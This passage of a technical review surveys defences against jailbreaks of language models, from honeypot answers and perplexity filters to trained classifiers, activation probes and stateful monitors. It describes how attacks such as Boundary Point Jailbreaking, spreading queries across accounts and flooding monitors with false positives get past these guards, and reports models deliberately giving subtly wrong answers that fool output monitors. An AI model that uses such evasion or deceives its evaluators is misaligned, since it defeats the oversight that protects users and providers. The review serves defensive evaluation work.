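In another experiment, the researchers had access to the model's weights and used a large set of genuinely harmful answers to optimise a short addition to the input. Honeypot training made this attack more successful in three of four cases, including a rise from 77% to 92% on Llama 3 8B with circuit breaking. The test had only 41 requests, and a black-box attacker could not use this method, but the findings suggest that it is risky to rely on results from attackers that seek only a judge's approval.

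Making a honeypot more convincing can also make it more harmful. Simko and colleagues generated four sets of honeypots, from obvious nonsense to highly structured answers. From the first set to the last, the average StrongREJECT score rose from 0.61 to 0.86 out of 1, and the share that the stricter judge rated usable rose from 14.5% to 76%. A response writer that repeatedly revises its answers to satisfy a judge, as ProAct's does, could also end up producing more harmful ones.

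### What legitimate users receive

Zhao and colleagues say that ProAct has no effect on usefulness, because scores on IFEval were identical with and without it. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions about things like length and format. Models rarely refuse such requests, so ProAct would almost never have intervened. In a sample of these tasks, it generated an average of only 3.4 extra tokens, far too few for a deceptive response.

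The people at risk are those whose legitimate requests the system wrongly refuses. ProAct acts whenever the model refuses, so it would treat a nurse asking about overdoses like an attacker if the model refused both. Soosahabi and Namsani argue that misdirection affects the same legitimate requests as blocking would, since both follow from the same detection decision. The number of people affected is the same, but the effect on each person is different. Someone who receives a refusal knows to look elsewhere, whereas a convincing false answer can lead an honest user to stop searching, as it does an attacker.

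Even an accurate detector could send most of its deceptive responses to legitimate users. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is an attack, and that the detector catches 95% of attacks but mistakes 0.5% of legitimate requests for attacks. Out of a million requests, it would respond deceptively to 950 attacks and 4,995 legitimate requests.

HoneyTrap's evaluation also leaves open how often the defence misleads legitimate users. Li and colleagues report average helpfulness scores between 7.1 and 8.4 for 100 benign conversations, but they do not list scores for the same models without HoneyTrap. Most of the conversations came from a general benchmark covering subjects such as writing, mathematics and coding, which are unlikely to trigger a safety system. A better test would use legitimate questions about medicine, security and other sensitive subjects, and count how many people received false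 answers and how many believed them.

False answers can also be dangerous. Russinovich audited the wrong answers from his defended models and found that 6.9% might have increased the hazard, compared with 1.3% of naturally flawed answers from undefended models. He notes that innocent people who use a modified copy of such a model may get confident false answers, and he considers disclosure a condition of deployment.

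### The honesty objection

Developers generally want their models to be honest, and deceptive responses are deliberate lies. If users know that a provider sometimes fabricates replies, even those who receive real answers have a reason to doubt them on sensitive subjects, where they may most need accurate information.

Deception can also spread beyond the intended cases. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2026) reports that some leading models already answered harmful requests with subtly wrong information, even when they had other options. The researchers found no clear cause for this behaviour, which varied unpredictably within model families, and they treat it as a sign that alignment is hard to control. Deliberately training models to deceive could make such behaviour harder to recognise as a fault. Simko and colleagues themselves warn that encouraging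 models to fool judges might cause wider misalignment.

Supporters of deception can point to its long history in computer security. Russinovich traces it to fabricated documents that the astronomer Clifford Stoll used against an intruder, an episode Stoll recounted in 1989. Even when a defender cannot keep an attacker out, deception can control what the attacker learns. Soosahabi and Namsani say their method aims to disrupt automated judges, not to persuade people.

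Deceptive responses are less like honeypots when they appear in the same chat window as ordinary answers. Legitimate users have little reason to open a fake server, so opening one even once is much stronger evidence of an intrusion than asking a single question that the model refuses.

It also matters which model writes the false replies. ProAct uses a separate response writer, so the main model does not have to learn to lie. Honeypot training does change the main model, but Simko and colleagues found little sign that this made it deceptive on ordinary questions. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models give true answers, improved in most of their comparisons. This is reassuring for general knowledge questions, but TruthfulQA does not cover legitimate questions that resemble harmful ones.

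False answers also make safety testing harder. In the strategic dishonesty study, they fooled every monitor that relied on the model's output, which made jailbreak benchmark scores unreliable. Simple classifiers that read the model's internal activity could detect the dishonesty, but outside testers usually cannot see that activity. A provider can mark deceptive responses in its private logs and give trusted testers access to them. Researchers without access might still report jailbreaks that never happened, and staff would have to spend time ruling them out.

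Deceptive responses are easiest to justify when a system has strong evidence of an automated attack and the requested information could do serious harm. Soosahabi and Namsani suggest starting misdirection once a defence detects a pattern of repeated malicious prompts, although in their experiments they replaced any reply that the guard flagged. After a single suspicious question, an honest refusal is better, even though it gives an attacker slightly more information.

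## Detecting an attack in a single prompt

A stateless detector needs no record of earlier queries, so it can block an attack on the first attempt. It has to be fast and use little compute because it checks every user message. Researchers have built detectors that look for seemingly random text, prompts that stop working after small changes, harmful meaning, and activity inside the model that suggests an attack.

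### Text that looks random

Some early automated jailbreaks added a string of apparent gibberish to a harmful request, and perplexity filters look for such strings. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model, which gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text of *n* tokens, *w*<sub>1</sub> to *w<sub>n</sub>*, *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024) defines it as

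$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log \Pr(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity filter blocks any prompt whose perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is to a language model, is above a chosen threshold. If the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Gibberish has a far higher perplexity than ordinary prose.

A filter that scores the perplexity of a whole prompt can miss a short string of gibberish. Suppose 180 tokens of ordinary text have a perplexity of 20, and 20 tokens of gibberish have a perplexity of 20,000. The perplexity of the whole prompt is only about 40. A windowed filter avoids this problem by scoring short stretches of text separately. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) tested both filters against attacks that also tried to keep their perplexity low. These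 attacks almost always passed the plain filter, but only 20% passed the windowed one, and pushing perplexity any lower stopped the attacks from working.

Neither version helps much against prompts that are already fluent, such as those that PAIR, TAP and X-Teaming write. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found this with a related attack, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads. Perplexity filtering worked very well against an attack that produced unreadable text and poorly against one that produced readable text. The filter can also block legitimate users, because code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity.

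Perplexity filters are now mostly of historical interest as a main defence. They may still be worth having as an extra check, since a model already computes the probabilities they need. But a low attack success rate for gibberish prompts is not evidence that a system would withstand an attacker model that writes normal sentences.

### Random changes to the prompt

Gibberish strings tend to stop working if a few of their characters change. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) uses this as a defence. It makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, runs the model on all of them and takes a majority vote on whether the attack worked. If each of ten altered copies had an independent 30% chance of producing a jailbreak, the chance that most of them would do so is less than 5%.

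Randomness can also make it harder for a feedback-driven attack to tell whether a change to its prompt helped. Suppose one version of a prompt gets through 30% of the time and a revised version 35% of the time. An attacker who sees only the outcomes would have to send each version about 1,400 times to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The vote partly undoes this effect, because the majority result across many copies is more predictable than the result for any single copy.

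Robey and colleagues reported that SmoothLLM resisted four kinds of attack, including PAIR, with a small loss of ordinary performance. In *DoubtProbe*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that attacks on SmoothLLM succeeded less than 1% of the time, but that it blocked 96% of harmless requests and took 14 times as long as the undefended model. The researchers may have configured some of their comparison systems badly, since Llama Guard 3 also blocked 81% of harmless requests in their tests. The delay is less surprising, because every copy of the prompt needs its own reply.

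*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) replaced the random character changes with rewrites that keep a prompt's meaning, and trained a small network to choose among them. This reduced the damage to ordinary requests. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since put much of their effort into guards trained to recognise harmful content directly.

### Guards trained from written rules

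The best-documented guards of this kind are Anthropic's. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, start from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. For chemical weapons, the permitted list includes explaining high-school chemistry, and the forbidden list includes acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. They turn the lists into a guard as follows:

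1. A language model without safety training writes requests covering both lists, along with replies to them.
2. Software adds variety by paraphrasing and translating the examples and by applying known jailbreak styles.
3. A model invents further attacks from descriptions of existing ones.
4. The researchers train classifiers on all of this, together with a large pool of harmless conversations.

If a new threat appears, the developer can edit the lists and generate new training data. The finished system has an input guard and an output guard. The output guard scores the reply after every token and stops it if the score crosses a threshold, so users can read the reply as it appears without waiting for the whole text to be checked.

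Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. An estimated 183 actively took part, spending more than 3,000 hours in total. They tried to get it to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten with at least half the detail that an unguarded model gave.

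The prototype achieved this while refusing about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which would make it useless as a product. An improved version added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate and 23.7% to the computation required. It cut the success rate of a large set of automatically generated jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. But this version covered only chemical weapons, and the human red team never attacked it, having spent its 3,000 hours on the prototype. With rules as broad as the prototype's, the improved method refused about 1.74% of traffic.

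The red team also found a software error outside the classifiers that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output guard had flagged a reply. Testing the classifiers alone would have missed this error, which is another reason to test the whole system.

### Checking the whole exchange

Further testing found that attackers could disguise a harmful conversation so that the prompt and the reply each looked harmless when read separately. The disguises also confused the model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that two disguises reduced Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other. The researchers expected attackers to find disguises that confused the model less, so they built an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt.

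The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the two older guards together. To save money, Cunningham and colleagues put it in a cascade. A cheap classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to an expensive classifier, which decides whether to block them. Let *c*<sub>1</sub> be the cost of the cheap check, *c*<sub>2</sub> the cost of the expensive one, and *r* the share of exchanges passed on. The average cost per exchange is

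$$C=c_1+r\,c_2$$

In the researchers' initial cascade, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. The cascade therefore used about 43% of the compute needed to run the second classifier on everything, and the first classifier accounted for roughly three-quarters of that. To save much more, the researchers needed a first check that used almost no compute.

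Cunningham and colleagues detect harmful content using the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes each token. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds up the results to give a harmfulness score. Because the model computes the activations anyway, the probe adds little computation. They estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate classifier. They average the score over neighbouring tokens so that one odd token does not trigger a block.

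In the final system, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the more compute-intensive classifier, and the system combines both scores to decide on those exchanges. By the formula above, this uses about an eighth as much compute as the earlier cascade, which matches the saving the researchers report.

A cascade also reduces false positives. The first check, a probe, can flag too much because its flags only send an exchange to the second check, which uses more compute. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the system's decisions did not affect users, the system would have refused 0.05% of queries. The second check cleared about 99% of the exchanges that the probe flagged. The design's weakness is that an attack the probe misses never reaches the second check.

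The table compares the four systems, with compute measured relative to the older pair of guards. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities found | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output guards | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
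| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 28% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade starting with a probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cost savings are clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain. One vulnerability in 198,000 queries is consistent with a true rate from almost zero to about 28 per million, a range that includes the oldest system's rate of 19 per million. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, which suggests but doesn't prove an improvement over the oldest. The bounty terms and some of the questions also changed between rounds.

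Participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. Participants also found none for the cascade of two classifiers, but according to a footnote in the paper, expert red-teamers outside the programme found one with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty result applies only to the participants and their methods, and other attackers may do better.

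Most conversations with a chatbot have nothing to do with weapons, so a refusal rate of one query in 2,000 across all traffic could mean a much higher rate for biologists and chemists. Cunningham and colleagues note that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. An evaluator should also measure the false positive rate in the affected fields.

### Probes for cyber misuse

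Google has put similar probes into Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that long prompts were the main technical difficulty. A probe that averages its score over a whole prompt can miss a short harmful passage in a very long one, just as a plain perplexity filter can miss a short string of gibberish. As with perplexity filters, the solution was to score short stretches of the prompt separately. Their preferred probe computes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and keeps the highest.

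The table compares this windowed probe with a simple averaging probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model instructed to classify prompts.

| Error | Averaging probe | Windowed probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless coding requests flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Attacks missed in very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
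| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks missed when disguised in a narrative | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Harmless security questions are hard for every system to classify because they resemble requests for an attack. All the probes were trained only on short prompts, so how well they handled long ones depended on their design. Training on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much.

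In Google's cascade, a probe classifies prompts that are clearly attacks or clearly harmless, and only uncertain ones go to a language model. One version had a lower overall error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide. In calculating overall error, Kramár and colleagues weighted a false positive on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare. That weighting makes sense for a consumer product, but someone assessing a dangerous capability would want to see the missed attacks separately.

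The last row of the table comes from what Kramár and colleagues call adaptive red teaming, but the attacker model rewrote each request only once and received no feedback. They had first built a search modelled on PAIR that told the attacker model whether each attempt had succeeded, but it did not do significantly better than the single rewrite. This is another sign that feedback may help less than its reputation suggests, at least in short searches. The researchers write that their techniques, including the probes, "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks".

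A newer probe, the Iris Cyber Probe, has better headline figures. The AI company Reflection AI built it for its Beam model, and Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. The probe keeps a running memory of the conversation, and it learned from about a million labelled passages, mostly from sessions in which a model uses tools. In a difficult test set, it detected 93.1% of harmful passages while flagging 5.44% of harmless sessions. Kimi K3, a general-purpose model used as a classifier, detected 72.7% at a similar setting. On 3,217 harmless sessions of ordinary coding, the probe flagged 0.56%.

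Its advantage did not extend to single requests without a surrounding session, where general-purpose models detected more harmful requests at low false positive rates. An evaluator should therefore test a guard on the kind of traffic it will handle.

Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that had already succeeded against Beam. The share of all attempts that succeeded without being flagged fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. The result is less reassuring when counted by task, because at least one attack still got through on 16 of the 88 harmful tasks, down from 77. An automated red-teaming agent generated the attacks without feedback from the probe, so an attacker who could test prompts against the probe might do better.

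### Checking what survives a summary

Probes need access to a model's activations, which a company using someone else's model usually doesn't have. DoubtProbe, the detector that Yin and colleagues propose, works from the text of the prompt alone:

1. A language model breaks the prompt down into a structured list of its parts.
2. A second call to the model rebuilds the request from the list, without access to the original.
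3. A third call compares the two versions and flags the prompt if important content has disappeared or changed.
4. Meanwhile, a separate call reads the original prompt and looks for harmful meaning.

The system blocks the prompt if either the comparison or the direct reading flags it. The comparison works because a jailbreak may scatter or disguise its harmful parts, and the list then tends to omit some of them. An honest request should appear in the list largely intact.

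On Qwen2.5-72B, DoubtProbe reduced the average ASR across nine sets of prepared attacks from 23.7% to 3.3%, while blocking 1.9% of harmless requests. In a test on only ten prompts, it added just 5% to response times, because the checks run while the target writes its reply. Response time is a poor measure of the computing required, though, since every prompt needs four extra calls to a large model.

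DoubtProbe did best against attacks with an artificial structure, such as requests disguised as code, and worst against role-play prompts, which are coherent and remain largely intact in the summary. About 25% of the role-play prompts in one well-known set still succeeded.

Yin and colleagues also ran three automated attacks directly against the defended system. PAIR succeeded on 10% of 100 requests, compared with 4.9% for PAIR prompts prepared in advance. That difference could be chance, and the two tests did not use all the same requests. But AutoDAN-GA, which evolves prompts over many generations, succeeded 22% of the time, nearly seven times the headline average of 3.3%. A buyer who saw only that average would have a poor idea of what a persistent attacker could do.

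### A search that beat the strongest guards

The most important evidence about these guards comes from Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the search guided only by "flagged" or "not flagged". In November 2025, Davies and colleagues used it to defeat Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and the input guard on OpenAI's GPT-5. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced the method in February 2026.

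They then asked the guarded models questions about biological misuse that the search had not used. They used a rubric to score each answer for specific technical details. Without the attack, the average score was 0% on both systems.

| Guard | Queries to find the jailbreak | Cost of queries | Average score | Best score in 50 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers | 660,000 | $330 | 25.5% | 39.9% |
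| Constitutional Classifiers, with simple follow-up prompting | Same jailbreak | Same jailbreak | 68% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5's input classifier | 800,000 | $210 | 75.6% | 94.3% |

The two companies' systems received different questions, so their scores are not directly comparable. The averages also exclude attempts that produced no answer, and counting those attempts would lower the averages. Even so, Anthropic confirmed that the jailbreak would have met its bounty programme's standard for a universal jailbreak.

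The low cost of the queries makes the attack look easier than it was. Davies and colleagues spent months developing it and used accounts that the companies had exempted from bans. An ordinary account would probably have been shut down after so many flags. The search defeated only the guards, so the researchers added a simple jailbreak that a person had found to get past the models' own refusals. They withheld some details of the method and watched experienced engineers try to reproduce it from the paper, which confirmed that a working version would need substantial further research. Anthropic designed its guards mainly to stop less skilled attackers with smaller budgets, and the result doesn't show that the guards fail against them.

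Thousands of hours of human effort can miss a weakness that a long automated search will find. Participants in an earlier public challenge spent about 3,700 hours on a version of Constitutional Classifiers and found one universal jailbreak. They sent a little over 300,000 messages, fewer than half as many as the automated search. People bring ingenuity that software may lack, but they can't try hundreds of thousands of small variations. Hours of red teaming therefore don't fully measure how hard someone has tested a guard, and evaluators should also report the number of queries.

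Davies and colleagues also attacked a simple guard, the small model GPT-4.1 nano with instructions to act as one, and needed only 25,000 to 30,000 queries. The commercial guards took more than 20 times as many, so their training had given them real protection. But a test with a budget of 100,000 queries would probably have found no universal jailbreak for either commercial guard.

### What the developers changed

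Anthropic and OpenAI both reproduced the attack and were working on mitigations when the paper came out. Neither appears to have published a full account of what it changed. Davies and colleagues pass on three early findings from Anthropic:

- Probes may resist the attack better than classifiers that read text.
- Training a guard on successful attack strings may help it detect new ones.
- Choosing at random between two similar guards for each query may help, even if each is vulnerable on its own.

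The random choice of guard uses part of the idea behind SmoothLLM, since an attacker can no longer be sure that a change in the verdict came from a change in the prompt. Davies and colleagues did not test their attack against guards with much randomness. The attack's strings look random to a human reader, so a windowed perplexity filter might also catch some of them. An evaluator would have to run the whole search with the filter in place to find out, because strings found without the filter are weak evidence of what a search would find with it.

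Later evidence suggests that the problem persisted. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (May 2026) tested jailbreaks on three Claude models with 25 harmful biology prompts and scored the results with Anthropic's latest deployed classifier. Boundary Point Jailbreaking avoided a block 92% to 100% of the time. It also reduced the models' capabilities by less than 5%, whereas earlier disguises had made the answers much weaker.

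The companies have updated their guards since then, though in response to other jailbreaks. According to a CybersecAsia trade report, *New AI jailbreak techniques expose limits of safety defenses prompt industry response*, Anthropic gave Claude Fable 5 a new classifier after Amazon researchers found a jailbreak, and says the classifier blocks that exploit more than 99% of the time. The same report says OpenAI added detection systems to GPT-5.6 after AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. Blocking a known exploit is necessary, but the 99% figure does not measure how long a new search for a jailbreak would take.

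Davies and colleagues doubt that any guard can fully prevent their attack by judging one interaction at a time. Their search set off many flags before it succeeded, but a stateless detector cannot use them. They recommend monitoring queries in batches as well, although *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (2026) found weaknesses in one way of doing that.

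## Detecting an attack across many queries and accounts

A long search for a jailbreak sets off many flags, because most of its prompts fail, and its prompts resemble one another, because most of them revise an earlier one. A stateful monitor records earlier queries to find these patterns. Boundary Point Jailbreaking needed hundreds of thousands of queries to defeat the strongest commercial guards, and a provider that looked at those queries together would have had plenty of warning.

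Attackers are harder to detect when they spread their prompts across more accounts. Suppose a guard flags half of an attacker's prompts but only one in 1,000 legitimate queries. An attacker who sends 10,000 prompts from 100 accounts gets about 50 flags on each account, far more than almost any honest user. If the same prompts come from 10,000 accounts, each account has at most one flag, and many honest users have one too, so counting flags per account is much less useful. But the prompts still resemble one another, so a monitor that compares queries from different accounts may find them.

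A stateful monitor cannot replace stateless guards, because a replayed jailbreak or a short TAP search leaves it little or nothing to find.

### The precedent in image classification

Stateful detection began with image classifiers, where an attack may send thousands of slightly different versions of one picture. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) built a detector that stores each account's recent images. A neural network converts every image into a list of numbers, and images that look alike get similar numbers. The detector measures each new image's average distance from the most similar images in the account's history, and the provider cancels the account if that distance is too small. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector would flag about 0.1% of ordinary images.

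They measured the defence by the number of accounts an attacker would need, assuming that opening each one requires something like a phone number or a valid credit card. Cancelling accounts achieves little if new ones are easy to open, so *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) instead compared each image with those from all users and rejected matches. Blacklight converts an image into a set of short codes, called a fingerprint, that stays nearly the same after small changes to the image. It detected most attacks within two to six queries, and no attack succeeded even when the attacker carried on after detection.

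Both teams tried to evade their own detectors and mostly failed. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, then adapted existing attacks to four such detectors, which raised the attacks' success rates from almost 0% to almost 100%.

### Why text is harder

Someone attacking an image classifier has to send similar queries, because the goal is to change a picture too slightly for a person to notice. Jailbreak prompts don't have this limit, and an attacker can make the same request in two prompts that share no important words, so a monitor for language models has to compare meanings.

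Legitimate users also send similar prompts. Thousands of students may ask about the same homework question, and thousands of programmers about the same error message. The problem is much less common with images, but *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, a 2026 paper, notes that a run of stills from a security camera could look like an attack. Similarity can select a group of prompts for a closer look, but judging whether the group is harmful requires other evidence.

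The monitor also has to cover all users' traffic together, because an attacker can open many accounts. A large provider therefore has to check each new prompt against a record of millions of others without noticeably delaying the reply.

### A monitor that groups prompts by meaning

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, designed a monitor that works across accounts. They built it for a different kind of misuse, in which an attacker splits a harmful cybersecurity task into innocent-looking pieces and gives them to AI agents in separate accounts. Their example is a real campaign against about 30 organisations, which Anthropic uncovered by piecing together evidence from separate sessions of its coding agent. The monitor tries to do this while the attack is still going on:

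1. A stateless detector scores each request, together with its conversation, for suspiciousness on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. An embedding model converts the same text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. The software compares this vector with the centre of every existing cluster, or group of similar requests. The request joins the closest cluster if it is similar enough, and otherwise starts a new one.
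4. If the request looks fairly suspicious, or if its cluster has built up enough suspicious requests from other sessions, the system calls a second language model.
5. The second model reads the request alongside the most suspicious related ones, and decides whether to allow it.

The comparison in step 3 is a short calculation. If *e* is the vector for the new request and *c<sub>j</sub>* is the centre of cluster *j*, the software finds the cluster with the largest value of

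$$e\cdot c_j$$

This is the dot product, which multiplies the matching numbers in two vectors and adds the results. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. A request at (0.8, 0.6) has dot products of 0.8 and 0.6 with clusters centred at (1, 0) and (0, 1), so it is closer to the first. The request joins that cluster if the threshold is 0.7, but starts a new one if the threshold is 0.9. A low threshold risks grouping unrelated requests together, while a high one risks splitting an attack among several clusters.

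The monitor stays fast because it compares each request with cluster centres instead of with every earlier request. If 100,000 earlier requests form 2,000 clusters, each new request needs only 2,000 comparisons. The second model is slow, but the system called it so rarely that about 99% of traffic had little extra delay.

The rule in step 4 lets weak signals add up. The system sums the highest suspiciousness scores in the cluster and calls the second model if the total passes a threshold. If the threshold is 2, five requests with scores of 0.5 would trigger the call, even though a stateless detector might have allowed all five.

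Brown and colleagues hid 50 attacks in ordinary traffic from coding agents and web assistants. They compared the stateful monitor with a standard one that used the same language model but judged each conversation separately. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any of the harmful requests in it.

| Benign conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Attacks caught | Benign conversations with a refusal |
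|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The stateful monitor did better at both ratios, but the test was still far easier than real traffic, where attacks are presumably much rarer than one conversation in 100. Even at that ratio, benign conversations with a refusal would outnumber attacks. In the researchers' example of 272 attack conversations among 27,200 benign ones, a false positive rate of 1.47% means the monitor would refuse something in about 400 benign conversations.

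They also gave a red team of six people two months to attack successive versions of the monitor, with full knowledge of how it worked. The team made more than 100,000 attacks using 1,159 user identities, which led to improvements in how the monitor groups related requests and discards old evidence. Although the monitor was designed for split-up tasks, it unexpectedly helped to catch ordinary jailbreaks too. People trying to get a jailbreak to work reused versions of it in different sessions and accounts, so the second model could read several versions together. The monitor flagged more of their requests as related activity built up in other sessions, while activity within the same conversation helped only at first.

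### A test against automated jailbreak searches

People wrote the red team's jailbreaks to complete a few hacking tasks. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, by Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, tests the same idea against automated searches. The paper's version of the monitor is stricter. When a cluster reaches five different prompts, a second model uses a sample of them to classify whether the group is an attack. If the model classifies it as one, the system blocks every later prompt that joins the cluster, whoever sends it.

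The researchers attacked 35 HarmBench requests. The attacker received one bit of feedback per query, "blocked" or "allowed", and could use any number of accounts, because the monitor had no account information. PAIR normally reads the target's replies, so the researchers changed it to work with this single bit. They ran each attack first against a stateless guard alone, and then against the same guard with the monitor added.

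| Attack | Query budget per request | ASR with the guard alone | ASR with the monitor added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Point Jailbreaking | 250,000 | 77% | 0% |
| PAIR | 9,600 | 80% | 9% |

The number of requests on which Boundary Point Jailbreaking succeeded fell from 27 to 0, and for PAIR it fell from 28 to 3. These are large effects, although no successes in 35 requests is still compatible with a true success rate of several per cent. A second monitor, which also groups prompts by a written summary of what each one asks for, reduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking's successes to zero too.

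The monitor works by cutting off the attacker's feedback. While a guard blocks some prompts and allows others, each answer helps the search, because even a fixed refusal reveals whether a prompt got through. Once the system blocks a cluster of similar prompts, they all get the same answer, and the attacker learns nothing from it.

Sabolić and colleagues mostly chose requests that are difficult for Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which favours the monitor because a longer search gives it more prompts to group. They also tried ten easier requests. Against the guard alone, the attack succeeded on all ten within about 12,000 queries. With the monitor added, it succeeded on none within 30,000. The second model recognised each attack within its first five queries, so the monitor evidently doesn't need a very long search to work.

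The test has other limitations. It counted an attack as successful if the system let the harmful request through, whether or not a model would then have answered it, so its success rates are not comparable with those for complete jailbreaks. Only one of the 35 requests came from HarmBench's chemical and biological category, and it concerned an illegal drug, so the results provide little evidence about chemical or biological weapons. The runs that produced the success rates also contained no legitimate traffic, so the monitor did not have to distinguish the attack from ordinary use. In Brown and colleagues' tests, that became harder as the amount of legitimate traffic grew.

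### What the monitor has to get right

According to Sabolić and colleagues, a monitor of this kind must put the attacker's prompts in the same group, recognise that the group is an attack, and avoid blocking too many legitimate users. When the researchers adapted their attacks to the monitor, the attacks succeeded up to 100% of the time.

Measuring grouping and recognition separately helps an evaluator find out why a monitor failed. To test grouping, the evaluator can replay the prompts from a recorded search and count how many clusters they form and how many prompts the system accepts before the first review. To test recognition, the evaluator can give the second model a mixture of attack clusters and legitimate clusters on similar subjects. If a monitor groups prompts badly, it may need a different embedding model or threshold, and improving the second model would not fix the grouping.

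The researchers built both monitors from general-purpose models with written instructions. Guards trained for the job might do better, as they did in tests of stateless detection. A monitor that linked prompts in other ways, such as by payment details or timing, might have different weaknesses.

### The cost to legitimate users

The monitor's protection was expensive. With the stateless guard alone, the FPR was 0.35%. With the monitor added, it was 3.5%. For every million legitimate queries, that means

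$$1{,}000{,}000\times 0.0035=3{,}500$$

$$1{,}000{,}000\times 0.035=35{,}000$$

wrongly blocked queries. The monitor therefore blocked an extra 31,500 legitimate queries in every million. For comparison, Anthropic's final system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* would have refused about 500 queries in a million of real traffic.

The monitor's wrong blocks probably don't fall at random, because after one mistake it keeps blocking every query that joins the same cluster, whereas a stateless guard blocks only the one query. If they were random, a person who sends 20 queries a day would have about a 7% chance of at least one wrong block that day with the guard alone, and a 51% chance with the monitor. With clustering, most people might never notice, while those who ask about an affected subject could lose all access to it. An evaluator should therefore report the FPR for particular subjects as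 well as the average, and check how long a wrong block lasts.

These rates come from public collections of chatbot conversations, and could differ on a provider's own traffic. The researchers also think that better instructions for the second model could reduce the FPR, but they did not try this. Others have also found the problem difficult. *TwinGate* (2026), which proposes a stateful defence for traffic without account information, compared that defence with a monitor that had an FPR above 10%, and called the monitor "practically unusable".

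One way to limit the damage is to check a suspicious cluster's later prompts more carefully instead of blocking them all. Brown and colleagues' version does roughly this, since the second model judges each request it receives separately. This takes more computing and would still give an attacker some useful feedback, but a wrong decision about one request would not automatically block the next person's. Nobody appears to have compared the two versions on the same traffic.

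An attacker can also raise the FPR deliberately, perhaps to annoy users so much that the provider turns the monitor off. In one of Sabolić and colleagues' tests, 250 queries from an attacker, about 0.1% of all traffic, raised the FPR by 5.2 percentage points. Added to the original 3.5%, that would mean about 87,000 wrongly blocked queries in every million. If a monitor blocks whole clusters, the evaluator should therefore measure its FPR both with and without an attack, and the provider should have a quick way to unblock a cluster when legitimate users start to complain.

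### Rate limits and bans

Rate limits and account bans also depend on past queries, but they are simpler than clustering. A rate limit caps the number of queries an account can send in a given time. At 100 queries an hour, a search of 600,000 queries would take 250 days with one account, or two and a half days with 100 accounts. The same limit hardly affects a TAP search of 50 calls, which would finish in half an hour, but it could seriously inconvenience a company that has built a product on the model.

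How long a monitor keeps its records also matters. Blacklight clears its stored fingerprints every day or so, and an attacker could pause after each detection until they are cleared. According to Feng and colleagues, Blacklight's developers estimated that even the fastest successful attack would take about three years this way. Jailbreak searches can be much shorter than attacks on images, so the same policy might protect a language model for only a few days. Keeping records longer gives more protection but also means storing more information about what people asked.

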